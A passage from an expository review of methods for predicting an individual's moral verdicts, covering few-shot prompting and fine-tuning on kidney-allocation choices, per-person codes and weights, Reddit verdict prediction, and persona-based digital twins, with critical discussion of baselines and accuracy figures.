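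However, the learners' lead is weaker evidence of individual differences than it appears. Dickerson and colleagues also fitted a tree and a network to everyone's pooled decisions, without identifying who made each one. These pooled learners give a rough baseline for prediction without information about the person. In the forced-choice version, the pooled tree scored 77.6% and the pooled network 76.6%. The tree fitted to one person did no better, at 76.6%, but the individual network scored 82.4%, about five points more than the best pooled learner. The comparison is approximate because the pooled learners had more training data and predicted only ten decisions per person.

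Even in a task where 20 decisions are informative, most of the individual network's accuracy reflects preferences that people share. McElfresh and colleagues found the same directions of preference in their fitted weights, which generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents. Gemini 2.5 Pro with examples was 13 points behind the best pooled learner, so its main problem was a poor estimate of what people in general would choose. Twenty decisions by a fairly typical person should have helped correct that estimate, but they helped only a little.

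Personal data helped more when people could choose to flip a coin. The individual network scored 76.1%, against 66.6% for the best pooled learner. People differed greatly in how often they flipped, and 26 of the 132 never did, so some of that advantage may come from learning each person's flip rate.

Accuracy also makes the network look better than it is. McElfresh and colleagues had fitted a network of the same size to 20 decisions per person from the same survey, and measured its log loss. In the forced-choice version, the median loss was 0.03 on the decisions it had trained on and 0.49 on new ones, so it had largely memorised its examples. A simple model with one weight per attribute and an allowance for indecision did slightly better on new decisions, at 0.47. With the coin flip as a third answer, the network's loss was 1.15, worse than the 1.10 for guessing at random among three answers.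 An assistant that relied on the network's confidence would often be badly misled.

Another explanation for the language models' results is that the examples were too weak to override the models' own preferences. A model that gives the same answer almost every time may need more than 20 decisions to change it. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored worse with the examples, so the examples probably changed some of their answers in the wrong direction. Counting how many predictions changed and repeating the experiment with shuffled decisions would show whether the models failed to respond to the examples or misinterpreted them. The set-up may also have added noise. Unless stated otherwise, models in this study kept earlier questions and answers in their context, so by the last question a model may have had 19 of its own guesses alongside the person's 20 decisions.

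In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) show more clearly how firm such preferences can be. They tested 12 models, seven of them with and without extended reasoning, on cases where two patients needed a kidney and one patient's drinking, drug use, smoking or diet might have contributed to the illness. Models and people rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models by default chose at random, and their answers described deciding on such grounds as unfair. Extended reasoning, if anything, made random choices more common. The study compares models with average human answers, so it doesn't show whether a person's own decisions could override the default. It does show that models' tendency to avoid random choices in the earlier study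 was not general.

Some respondents were also undecided, which limits how accurate any predictor can be, as the retest studies of kidney choices show. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study based on interviews with members of the public, questions whether people have the stable, well-defined preferences that such models assume. Indecision helps explain why the best learner reached only 82%, but it can't explain the gap between the learners and the language models, because both predicted the same people.

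### Training on everyone's decisions

Dickerson and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained four open models on 30 of each person's 40 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the remaining ten. In the forced-choice version, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, and the other three models gained 15 to 17 percentage points. When a coin flip was allowed, Qwen's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. After training, the models' predictions were closer to the human pattern on drinking and dependents, and they began to include coin flips.

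None of these results show individual prediction, because the input describes the two patients but not the person deciding. The same people appear in training and test, but if Nora and Omar judged the same pair, the model would give the same probabilities for both. Its gains must therefore come from a better estimate of what the group tends to choose. Qwen's 76.7% is almost exactly what the pooled learners scored. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes a similar limit in an earlier algorithm, which used one set of scores for all respondents and so would always save a patient of the highest-scoring type over one of the next-highest.

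More than 60% of the coin flips the trained models predicted were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the flips people made. A model that doesn't know who is answering can learn roughly how often people flip, but it can't tell people who flip constantly from those who never do.

### Newer models and cases in ordinary prose

The language models in the individual experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may learn more from the same 20 decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, which is mildly encouraging, but DeepSeek-R1, another model that reasons at length before answering, gained only one point. Dickerson and colleagues always used 20 examples and reported accuracy, not log loss. They also didn't try giving a model another person's decisions, which would have tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain came from learning about the individual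 or about what people generally prefer.

The experiment is also weak evidence about cases like Nora's. Nobody has reduced the niece's assurance to her dying aunt to three numbers, and a small learner can't start until someone decides which features to record. That choice is a moral judgment, because leaving out the aunt's peace of mind would make the case look like any other lie. A language model can read the story as written, but this is no advantage in the kidney task, which lists every relevant fact. Few-shot prompting may therefore compare better with small learners on everyday dilemmas, but we can't estimate how much better from the kidney results.

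## Models fitted to people's verdicts

The kidney models that Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned had no information about whose decision they were predicting. Predicting Nora's verdicts requires training that fits some numbers to verdicts she has already given. Those numbers can be a code for her inside one large network, a small model of her own, or weights on a list of features that is the same for everyone. The choice affects how many verdicts she has to give and whether she can be added after training has finished.

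### A code, a separate model or a set of weights

A network with personal codes trains on many people's verdicts at once. Most of the network is shared, and each person has a code, a small set of numbers that adjusts the output for them. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tried two sizes of code in a network that reads a text and scores three possible answers. The small code adds one number to each score, whatever the text, so a person who often gives a certain answer gets a positive number for it. The large code has 771 numbers, which turn the network's summary of the text into that person's own three scores, so the predicted verdicts can be stricter for some texts and more lenient for others.

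The 23 people in that study had labelled about 5,000 texts each on average, and a dozen verdicts would be far too few to fit 771 numbers. Someone new has no code, so researchers would have to continue training on her verdicts or compute a code from something they already know about her. This may be easy for the small code, because Ren and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the learned numbers with a simple measure of how often each person gave each answer.

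A separate model for each person learns nothing from other people, so a newcomer only needs to supply enough verdicts of her own. The number needed depends on the cases. The small learners on kidney decisions could work with 20 because three numbers described each patient. A model that reads stories needs many more. Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, trained a separate text classifier for each of 30 people, with just under 500 verdicts per person on average. They still thought too little data was one reason for their low scores.

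Shared features reduce what each person must supply. Researchers describe every option by the same list of features and fit only the weight that each person gives to each feature. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, write such a rule as

$$s_\theta(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_d x_d,$$

where $x_k$ is how much of feature $k$ an option has, $\theta_k$ is the person's weight for that feature, and the option with the higher score ranks first. A new person needs to make only enough choices to estimate $d$ weights. The drawback is that no weight can express a concern that is missing from the list.

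Baharav and colleagues study how to combine many people's weights into one fair rule, rather than how to predict one person's judgments. They report that people's weights were fairly similar in three sets of real choices, about self-driving cars, kidney patients and food donations. In such cases, one set of weights for everybody would predict almost as well as personal ones, so Nora's own data would add little.

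### Predicting Reddit commenters

Two studies from 2022 tried to predict the verdicts of individual commenters on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. Both used small language models of the time, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

About 70% of the verdicts in both studies side with the poster, so both teams report macro F1, either alongside accuracy or instead of it. The F1 score for each answer combines two measures: the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are correct, and the share of real instances of that answer that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. A predictor that always sided with the poster would have an accuracy of 70% but a macro F1 of only 41, while random guessing would score about 50.

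Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, used 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters, each of whom had given more than five. Their model took as input only the title of a post and a representation of the commenter. The simplest representation was an identification number. Others used the person's comments on other posts, either by averaging their vectors or by putting a random sample in front of the title. Of the two most elaborate, one used a model trained to recognise who wrote a comment, and the other used a network linking people who had judged the same posts.

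When the researchers split the verdicts at random, so that the post and commenter behind a test verdict could both also appear in training, accuracy was between 84% and 86%. The table shows accuracy when they held out whole situations or whole commenters.

| How the model represented the commenter | New situations: accuracy | New situations: macro F1 | New commenters: accuracy | New commenters: macro F1 |
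|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification number | 66.7% | 55.0 | 84.3% | 81.1 |
| Average of past comments | 66.5% | 56.2 | 86.0% | 83.2 |
| Sample of past comments in the input | 69.6% | 52.9 | 70.2% | 41.2 |
| Model that recognises writers | 68.4% | 56.1 | 85.2% | 82.3 |
| Network of people who judged the same posts | 67.8% | 54.4 | 85.6% | 82.7 |
| Always siding with the poster | 71% | 41 | 70% | 41 |

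The high scores for new commenters come mostly from other people's verdicts. The version that used only an identification number, which carries no information about a new commenter, was right 84.3% of the time. Its training data included other commenters' verdicts on the same posts, so it had probably learned which posters the crowd condemned. It is therefore almost a baseline with no information about the person, and using the average of past comments raised accuracy by 1.7 points over it. Pasting comments into the input did much worse, with an accuracy of 70.2% and a macro F1 of 41.2, exactly the scores a model gets by siding with the poster every time.

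On new situations, with no earlier verdicts to help, every version was less accurate than always siding with the poster. Macro F1 was still better than guessing, so the models found some of the rarer verdicts. Plepi and colleagues had trained them with a method meant to correct for the imbalance between the two answers, which may have reduced accuracy. They did not test a model that read only the title, so we can't tell how much of the 53 to 56 came from knowing the commenter. The paper's text-only models did an easier task, inferring a verdict from the comment that expressed it.

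The same gap weakens one of Plepi and colleagues' main conclusions, that personal data helps more when the people in conflict are closer. Scores were highest for conflicts within families, lower for those between friends, and lowest for those between strangers or co-workers. But family conflicts may be easier for any model to predict, and only a baseline without personal data could rule that out. Accuracy was also slightly higher for commenters with more verdicts in the training data, with a correlation of about 0.2.

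Lee and Goldwasser studied far fewer people in more depth. They took 30 of the forum's most active commenters, who had each given between 298 and 965 verdicts, for a total of 14,391 verdicts on 9,663 situations. They first trained parts of the model on another 66,603 verdicts by the same people. They kept the situations' existing split into training and test data, and the same 30 people appeared in both.

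For each person, the researchers sorted past comments by the topic of the post, such as pets, weddings or roommates. From each of 20 topics, they kept the six comments with the most words from a dictionary of moral vocabulary, 120 in all. The network learned how much weight to give each comment when it judged a new situation. It also received five rules of thumb about the situation, such as "It is okay to not want to randomly make new friends." People had written many of these rules for an earlier dataset, and Lee and Goldwasser added reversed versions so that there were rules supporting both sides.

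| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.8 |
| Separate classifier for each person | 58.6 |
| The same, with advance training on the extra verdicts | 59.1 |
| Rules of thumb, no past comments | 59.7 |
| Random numbers in place of the past comments | 59.2 |
| Past comments, no rules of thumb | 60.8 |
| Past comments and rules of thumb | 61.1 |

The full model scored 2.4 points higher than the separate classifiers. Those classifiers had also learned from each person's own verdicts, so the difference doesn't measure the gain over a model without personal data. The model with past comments scored 1.4 points higher than one that had only the rules, and 1.9 points higher than one that had random numbers in place of the comments. The researchers chose the models' settings by their scores on the test data, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

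They hoped that the weights on comments and rules would explain each prediction. But when they checked rules whose meaning they had labelled by hand, the rule with the most weight supported the model's prediction only 56% of the time. A reader who took that rule as the reason for the prediction would often be misled.

Another of their tests compared specific cases with general principles. They rewrote each of ten situations as a choice between values. For example, a man's plan to do few household chores if his wife gave up her job became a preference for fairness over helping a partner. The model's accuracy on the 162 verdicts rose from 51% to 58%. The model may have learned people's general priorities better than how to apply them, but with only ten situations the difference could easily be chance.

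### Labelling the moral values in a text

The June 2026 study by Ren and colleagues has a much better baseline, but it does not predict verdicts. Its data come from 23 trained annotators, who read tweets and marked which moral values each tweet expressed. For each of five areas (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), an annotator could mark the virtue, the opposite vice, or neither. If a tweet praises soldiers for never questioning an order, an annotator might mark it as expressing respect for authority and still think the praise misguided. Annotators' morals may well affect what they notice in a tweet, but so may their reading habits and how strong a hint they need before marking a value.

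The dataset has 35,108 tweets, most of them with three or four annotators. The researchers kept all the labels for a tweet together in either the training or the test data, so the model could not learn the crowd's answers to test tweets during training. They trained a BERT language model once without codes for the annotators, once with a small code and once with a large one, and kept the training the same wherever they could. Averaged over the five areas, macro F1 was 62.6 without codes, 66.8 with the small code and 72.8 with the large one.

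The small code cannot take the text into account, so its 4 points of the 10-point gain come from how often each annotator uses each label. The other 6 points, which the larger code adds, come from differences that depend on what the tweet contains. Shuffling a person's verdicts in a prompt, as described in the previous section, would separate the same two effects.

The codes generally helped most where the annotators agreed least. Macro F1 rose from 56.3 to 72.9 on purity and from 57.3 to 71.3 on authority, but only from 69.7 to 74.9 on fairness. Loyalty fits the pattern less well, since agreement was low there too but the gain was about the same as for care. A person's leanings in one area did not always carry over to another. For example, two annotators who saw mostly the same kind of tweets were both quick to mark harm and slow to mark care, but on fairness one tended to mark nothing and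 the other did the opposite.

A code may be reliable only for cases like those the person has already judged. The researchers had the model predict all 23 annotators' labels for each tweet, then compared the average prediction with the combined human label. With the large codes, the match was much worse than for a model trained on combined labels. Ren and colleagues think this is because many of the codes were being applied to tweets on subjects the annotator had never labelled. If Nora had judged only family quarrels, a code fitted to her verdicts might do as badly on a dispute at work.

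### Ten named dimensions and a weight for each

When someone prefers one option to another, the options usually differ in many ways, and the choice doesn't reveal which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that she likes small classes, not that she prefers names early in the alphabet. A statistical model that works with thousands of numbers per option lacks this common sense. But a language model can easily list plausible reasons for a choice, and the paper's method uses those reasons to decide which differences the statistical model should consider.

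For moral dilemmas, the researchers started with 300 actions from a collection of everyday dilemmas. They sampled 100 pairs, some similar and some very different, and asked a language model for five reasons to prefer each action. The model then merged the reasons into recurring themes and condensed the themes into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends. The "privacy" dimension, for example, ranges from actions that involve public exposure at the low end to actions that protect personal boundaries at the high end.

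The experiment used ten dimensions: moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and a preference for structure. None of them is about harm to others or fairness, which is surprising for a list meant to cover moral choices. The researchers had picked the ten from a longer list by how much the descriptions of the actions varied on each one, not by how much each one influenced people's choices.

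Next, the method scores every action on every dimension. A language model compares two actions at a time and decides which has more of, say, privacy, or that the difference is negligible. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers discard answers that change with the order. They turn the remaining comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

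$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely.

The researchers also score actions that the language model has not compared. They represent each action as a vector of 4,096 numbers from an embedding model, and for each dimension they find the direction in this space that best reproduces the existing scores. An action's score is its position along that direction. Up to this point, the method has used no data from participants.

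The same Bradley-Terry model then learns how much weight one person gives each of the ten dimensions. Her score for an action is the weighted sum of its positions on those dimensions, where $\theta$ is her list of weights. The chance that she prefers A to B follows the formula for kidney patients in the previous section, with the ten dimensions in place of age, drinks and dependents.

In the experiment, each participant made 20 choices, which are few for estimating ten weights. The method therefore allows for the person's own corrections as well. After a choice, the screen shows three statements inferred from it, such as "You value Tradition Adherence", about the dimensions on which the two actions differed most. The person can correct these, and the method averages the corrected values into a first estimate of her weights, $\bar\theta$. The final weights minimise

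$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} -\ln p_t + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the weights give to her actual choice $t$. The first term is her total log loss. The second discourages large weights, which a few choices could otherwise produce by luck. The third pulls the weights towards her corrections, and setting $\mu$ to zero ignores them.

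### The experiment with 450 people

Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited 450 people online to choose between pairs of actions from the dilemmas. They asked "Which action is more ethical or understandable?", which combines two judgments, since Nora might find a lie understandable without thinking it ethical. The participants also compared two actions instead of giving a verdict on one.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. One group only made choices, another could accept or remove each inferred statement, and the third could set each statement to one of five levels: "downplay", "underweight", "are neutral about", "value" or "prioritize". To measure accuracy, the researchers hid one of a person's 20 choices, fitted the weights to the other 19 and predicted the hidden one, repeating this for every choice.

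The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over a baseline that depended on the condition. For people who only made choices, the baseline was a model fitted to the same person's choices, but with ten random directions in place of the ten named dimensions. For the other two groups, it was the model with named dimensions but without the person's corrections. The first gain column uses values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that the researchers chose on some participants and tested on others, and the second uses the values from the experiment itself.

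| Condition | People | Baseline | Gain, tuned settings | Gain, settings used live | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 153 | Ten random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | – |
| Accept or remove statements | 146 | Named dimensions, no corrections | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Set the level of each statement | 151 | Named dimensions, no corrections | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |

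A gain of 8.1 points means between one and two more correct predictions out of 20 per person. The corrections added about one more correct prediction in the accept-or-remove group and about half of one in the other group. With the settings used live, the gain from setting levels was small enough to be due to chance. The more flexible form of editing therefore didn't produce better predictions, at least for moral dilemmas. The corrections helped less as the person made more choices.

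The named dimensions also beat another set of ten directions chosen to capture as much of the variation between the texts as possible. The named ones capture only 58% as much of that variation, so their advantage must come from which differences they capture. This supports the idea that a language model's reasons are a useful guide to which differences matter to people.

After the 20 choices, participants in the two editing groups saw two profiles of their most and least valued dimensions, one that used their corrections and one based on their choices alone. On average, they mildly preferred the profile with corrections, on a six-point scale centred on zero. They also rated its predictions on new pairs as more accurate, by 0.43 points in the accept-or-remove group and 0.81 in the other. Sorensen and colleagues had left open whether people feel that a written profile represents them, and these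 ratings are some evidence that editing helps.

People's approval is a poor guide to accuracy, though. In a parallel study, 449 people chose between films. Those who could accept or remove statements preferred the edited profile more strongly than any group in the moral study did (+1.07), but their edits did not improve the predictions (−0.7 points). They may have preferred it because they recognised their own corrections or liked having control over the profile.

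The experiment has no baseline that predicts a person's choices without using any of them. If nearly everyone tends to pick the action with more moral integrity, weights on the named dimensions would pick up this common preference much more easily than weights on ten random directions. So some of the 8.1 points, perhaps most of them, may reflect what participants share. The researchers have released the participants' choices, so someone could check this by fitting one set of weights to all the participants but one and testing it on that person.

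They also did not compare the method with a written list of principles, with a language model that reads the person's 20 choices, or with another participant's weights. No participant repeated any choices later, so the limit that people's own inconsistency places on accuracy is unknown. The paper reports exact accuracies only for simulated participants, whose choices followed two or three of the ten dimensions with some randomness. For the simulated group that only made choices, accuracy was 52% with random directions and 59% with the named dimensions. Because the simulated choices were generated from the named dimensions, the 59% suggests that 20 noisy choices give only a rough estimate of ten weights.

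### Weighing one principle against another

Weights can still settle conflicts between principles, which a bare list cannot do. Omar's list contained "keep promises" and "prevent serious harm", but it didn't show how he would judge the brother who told his sister's doctor that she was driving without her epilepsy medicine. A weighted model treats the two principles as dimensions and the case as a choice between telling the doctor and staying silent.

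Suppose Omar's weights are 0.8 for promises and 1.2 for preventing harm. Telling the doctor breaks a solemn promise, so it is 2 points lower than silence on the first dimension. It prevents a likely crash, so it is 1.5 points higher on the second. The sum is

$$0.8 \times (-2) + 1.2 \times 1.5 = 0.2,$$

which gives a 55% chance that Omar sides with telling. If the danger were remote, worth only 0.5 points, the sum would be −1.0 and the chance 27%. If the danger were as serious as before but the promise had been casual, worth 0.5 points instead of 2, the chance would be 80%. The weights decide every such conflict, and the answer changes with how much is at stake on each side. Principle supremacy, the measure from Buyl and colleagues, ignores the stakes.

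The ratio between Omar's two weights represents his priorities, and their overall size represents how predictably he follows them. Halving both would leave the more likely answer the same in every case but bring all the forecasts closer to 50%.

A weighted model adds no evidence about Omar beyond the verdicts he has given. Three of his six verdicts concerned promises and three concerned harm, so if the differences in all six cases were equally large, the method would give both principles the same weight. The forecast for the seventh case would then depend entirely on whether the crash scored higher than the broken promise. In the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues, those scores come from a language model's comparisons, so common opinion about how serious things are can still affect the result. The benefit to Omar is that he can see the two weights and the two scores and object to any of them.

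Some moral views don't fit a weighted sum. If Omar would keep a promise whatever the danger, no finite weight can represent that, because a large enough harm would always outweigh the promise. A weighted sum also can't represent an exception, such as that a promise made under threat doesn't count, unless threats are a separate dimension. A written principle can state either view in one sentence.

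## Describing the person to the model

The methods in the last three sections start from verdicts a person has already given. Persona conditioning does not need them, because the prompt describes the person instead.

The shortest descriptions list demographic facts: Nora is 58, works as a nurse and goes to church. A longer one might add questionnaire scores, such as how agreeable she is or how highly she values tradition. A survey history contains hundreds of her answers on many topics, and an interview transcript contains her own account of her life. Richer descriptions take more of her time, and they help only if the extra detail is relevant to the question.

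### Why demographics often add little

Demographic facts improve a prediction only when groups differ enough. Suppose 70% of people over 50 and 60% of younger people condemn a man who joins his friends near the front of a queue, and the two groups are the same size. A model would put 65% on "wrong" without Nora's age and 70% when given her age of 58. The more likely verdict is "wrong" in both groups, so adding age does not change accuracy, and the average log loss falls only from 0.647 to 0.642.

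Knowing a person's party can help much more on political questions. Suppose 80% of one party's voters support a new tax, 25% of the other's do, and the parties are equally large. Always predicting "support" is right 52.5% of the time, while predicting each party's majority view is right 77.5% of the time. If the predictions are probabilities instead, knowing party lowers the log loss from 0.69 to 0.53. Party should also help on moral questions that divide the parties, such as abortion, but it probably reveals much less about what Nora thinks of praise for a bad haircut.

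### Agents built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) compared several ways of describing the same people to a model. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, asking set questions that ranged from their life story to their views on current issues, and following up on their answers. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality questionnaire, several economic games and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

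The researchers then put one kind of description at a time into a model's prompt and told it to imitate the person. The table gives results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, using Claude Opus 5.5, the model in the paper's latest revision. Normalised accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated when asked again.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
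|---|---|---|
| No model: always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Her interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Her interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Kinzinger and Hartmann cite lower figures from an earlier version of the study: 0.74 for demographics, 0.83 for interviews and 0.86 for interviews with surveys. These figures are probably lower because the researchers first used GPT-4o, an older model.

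Given a person's demographics, the model closed about a twentieth of the gap between the score for always giving the most common answer and the score for people's own consistency. It closed about half the gap with the interview, and about two thirds with the interview and survey together. With demographics, the model's answers matched those of a model with no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the person's own answers only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, they matched the no-information model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

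Poor use of demographics doesn't fully explain their weak result. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, so it could learn how demographics relate to each answer. It reached 62.2% with demographics alone and 75.2% with interviews and surveys.

Where demographics influenced the model, it tended to rely on them too heavily. Among the real participants, the correlation between an attitude and political ideology averaged 0.26 in size. Among the simulated participants, it averaged 0.57 when the model was given demographics and 0.38 when it was given interviews and surveys. If the prompt describes Nora as conservative, the model is likely to overestimate the chance that she holds any given view it associates with conservatives.

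Some of the interview's advantage comes from answers it contains. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. Using this information is a legitimate way to predict survey answers, but an interview is much less likely to contain Nora's verdict on a case she has never considered.

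Some answers to the General Social Survey's questions on religion and family life are close to moral views, but most of the survey's questions don't ask people to judge a case. The study's economic games came closer to moral conduct, because participants decided how much real money to share with, or entrust to, other people. No kind of description helped the model much in predicting their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Always predicting the average choice was off by 0.28, and when participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake.

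One of the five experiments tested how intent affects the harm people perceive, and another tested people's willingness to harm others they see as less than human. The simulated effects were typically 8.2 times too large when the model was given demographics and 4.9 times too large when it was given interviews and surveys. Because the researchers compared average effects in these experiments, not individuals, the results provide little evidence about whether a description of Nora can predict whom she would blame. Five of the researchers co-founded or hold shares in companies that develop such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding them.

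### Digital twins built from survey answers

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested survey histories on a wider range of new questions. Each digital twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The new questions came from 19 studies in 2025, in which 1,784 of these people took part. The topics included privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing news. The twins answered the same questions, giving 164 outcomes to compare.

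This study's accuracy score gives partial credit for close answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. Because of this partial credit, the figures can't be compared directly with those of Park and colleagues. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
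|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A summary roughly a tenth as long as the full history did about as well. Even the model with no information about the person had a small positive correlation, because participants saw different versions of some questions.

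The full history made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics, but it raised the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with two people of similar background who rate how little control they feel over their lives. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. With demographics alone, both twins might answer 3. With full histories, they might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off either way, but only the histories put the two people in the right order. Subtracting a point from both history-based answers would make them exact, but a researcher would need some real answers to that question to know this. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that Nora is stricter than Omar about broken promises and still predict the wrong verdict for both.

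The twins also stayed close to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of the model with no information, by 0.132 from those of the model with demographics, and by 0.252 from those of the real people. Part of the problem was the data, since even 500 answers that reveal a great deal about a person may not help much in predicting her view of an online advertisement. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on the same histories and up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, but its correlation was still below 0.29.

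A few of the new studies touched on moral questions. In one about whether fees and surcharges were fair, the twins' answers were close to the real ones on average but varied less from person to person, and the twins exaggerated liberals' support for regulating prices. In a study of redistribution, the twins were more willing than the participants to pay taxes for everyone's health care and more inclined to believe that people are fair. These comparisons concern averages. Across all the studies, the twins predicted differences between individuals better on questions about conflict or helping others, and worse on political questions and those where one answer is more socially acceptable. Moral cases can combine these features. For example, an assistant might predict that Nora condemns a lie because that is the more socially acceptable answer, when she excuses it.

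### Relevant answers and long histories

Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a German household survey and tested them on 183 questions answered by 500 people. Their best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure from Peng and colleagues, probably because the histories and the test questions came from the same survey, which covers related facts about work, family and household. The test was easier than predicting answers to a new study, but still useful, since a firm might want to fill gaps in its own survey. The gains also shrank as they added the less informative quarter of the questions.

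In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had digital twins fill in a personality questionnaire after receiving everything known about the person, only the features most relevant to personality, only demographics, or nothing. Twins given only the relevant features did nearly as well as those given everything, and both did better than those given only demographics. This suggests that a few of Nora's verdicts on similar cases might help more than a long account of her life, though the study did not test moral verdicts.

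Zhang and Ma also show why two kinds of correlation should be kept separate. One measures how well the twins rank different people's answers to the same question, and the other measures how well a twin ranks one person's answers to different questions. Across 17 reasoning and judgment tasks, the correlation between people was mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks it was no better than expected from random answers. The correlation within one person's answers was medium to large. But a model can score well on this second measure without any information about Nora, because it has learned that most people judge theft more harshly than queue-jumping. A high correlation within one person's answers is therefore weak evidence that a twin is specific to her.

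One of those tasks concerned omission bias, which is a greater reluctance to cause harm by acting than to allow it by doing nothing. In a vaccine scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused it, depending on the model. If 45% of a group refuse and only 1% of their twins do, the twins must be wrong about at least 44% of the group, mostly people who refused. The twins would barely reflect the views those people had given.

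### Invented people and moral questions

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, occupation and hobbies. Answering as each persona, the models rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale.

To measure how much the ratings varied, the researchers calculated how many of the five answers the personas effectively used:

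$$E = \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + p_3^2 + p_4^2 + p_5^2},$$

where $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the shares of personas who chose each answer. If everyone gives the same answer, $E$ is 1, and if all five are equally common, it is 5. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average was 1.20. That is what we would get if 91% of the personas chose one answer and 9% chose another. On 17 scenarios, all of its personas gave the same rating. For the other models, the average ranged from 1.83 to 4.27.

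A model's ratings can vary more even if the model isn't using the descriptions. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. The rest might come from other attributes or from chance. The study has no human ratings of these scenarios, so we can't tell how much the ratings for conservatives and liberals should have differed. Most of the models were fairly small, and the largest commercial models might behave differently.

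The same study shows that models can also exaggerate descriptions. On a personality questionnaire, the models that best preserved the order of personas assigned low, neutral and high levels of a trait also pushed the groups much too far apart. The average gap between low and high personas was more than six times the typical spread within a group, while personality researchers already consider a gap of twice that spread huge. Questionnaire scores could therefore mislead a model about Nora. If the prompt describes her as highly agreeable, the model may play someone who agrees with everything.

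Describing a person to a model can considerably shift its answers about general moral values. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models 100 personas and a 30-item questionnaire, scored from 0 to 5, on the importance of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They asked each question ten times per persona. The standard deviation of the personas' average scores on each question, averaged over the questions, was between 0.66 and 1.04 points, depending on the model. When the same persona answered the same question repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 0.01 points for the most stable model and 0.30 for the least stable ones.

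So personas moved these scores much more than chance did, while in the other study politics barely affected ratings of particular scenarios. These results are compatible because the studies used different models and personas, and a persona could change a model's answers about authority in general without changing its rating of a disobedient employee. Neither study shows whether descriptions of real people move the answers in the right direction. A model that raised Nora's authority score by a point would count as responsive to its persona even if she cared less about authority than most people.

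### Sounding like a person and predicting one

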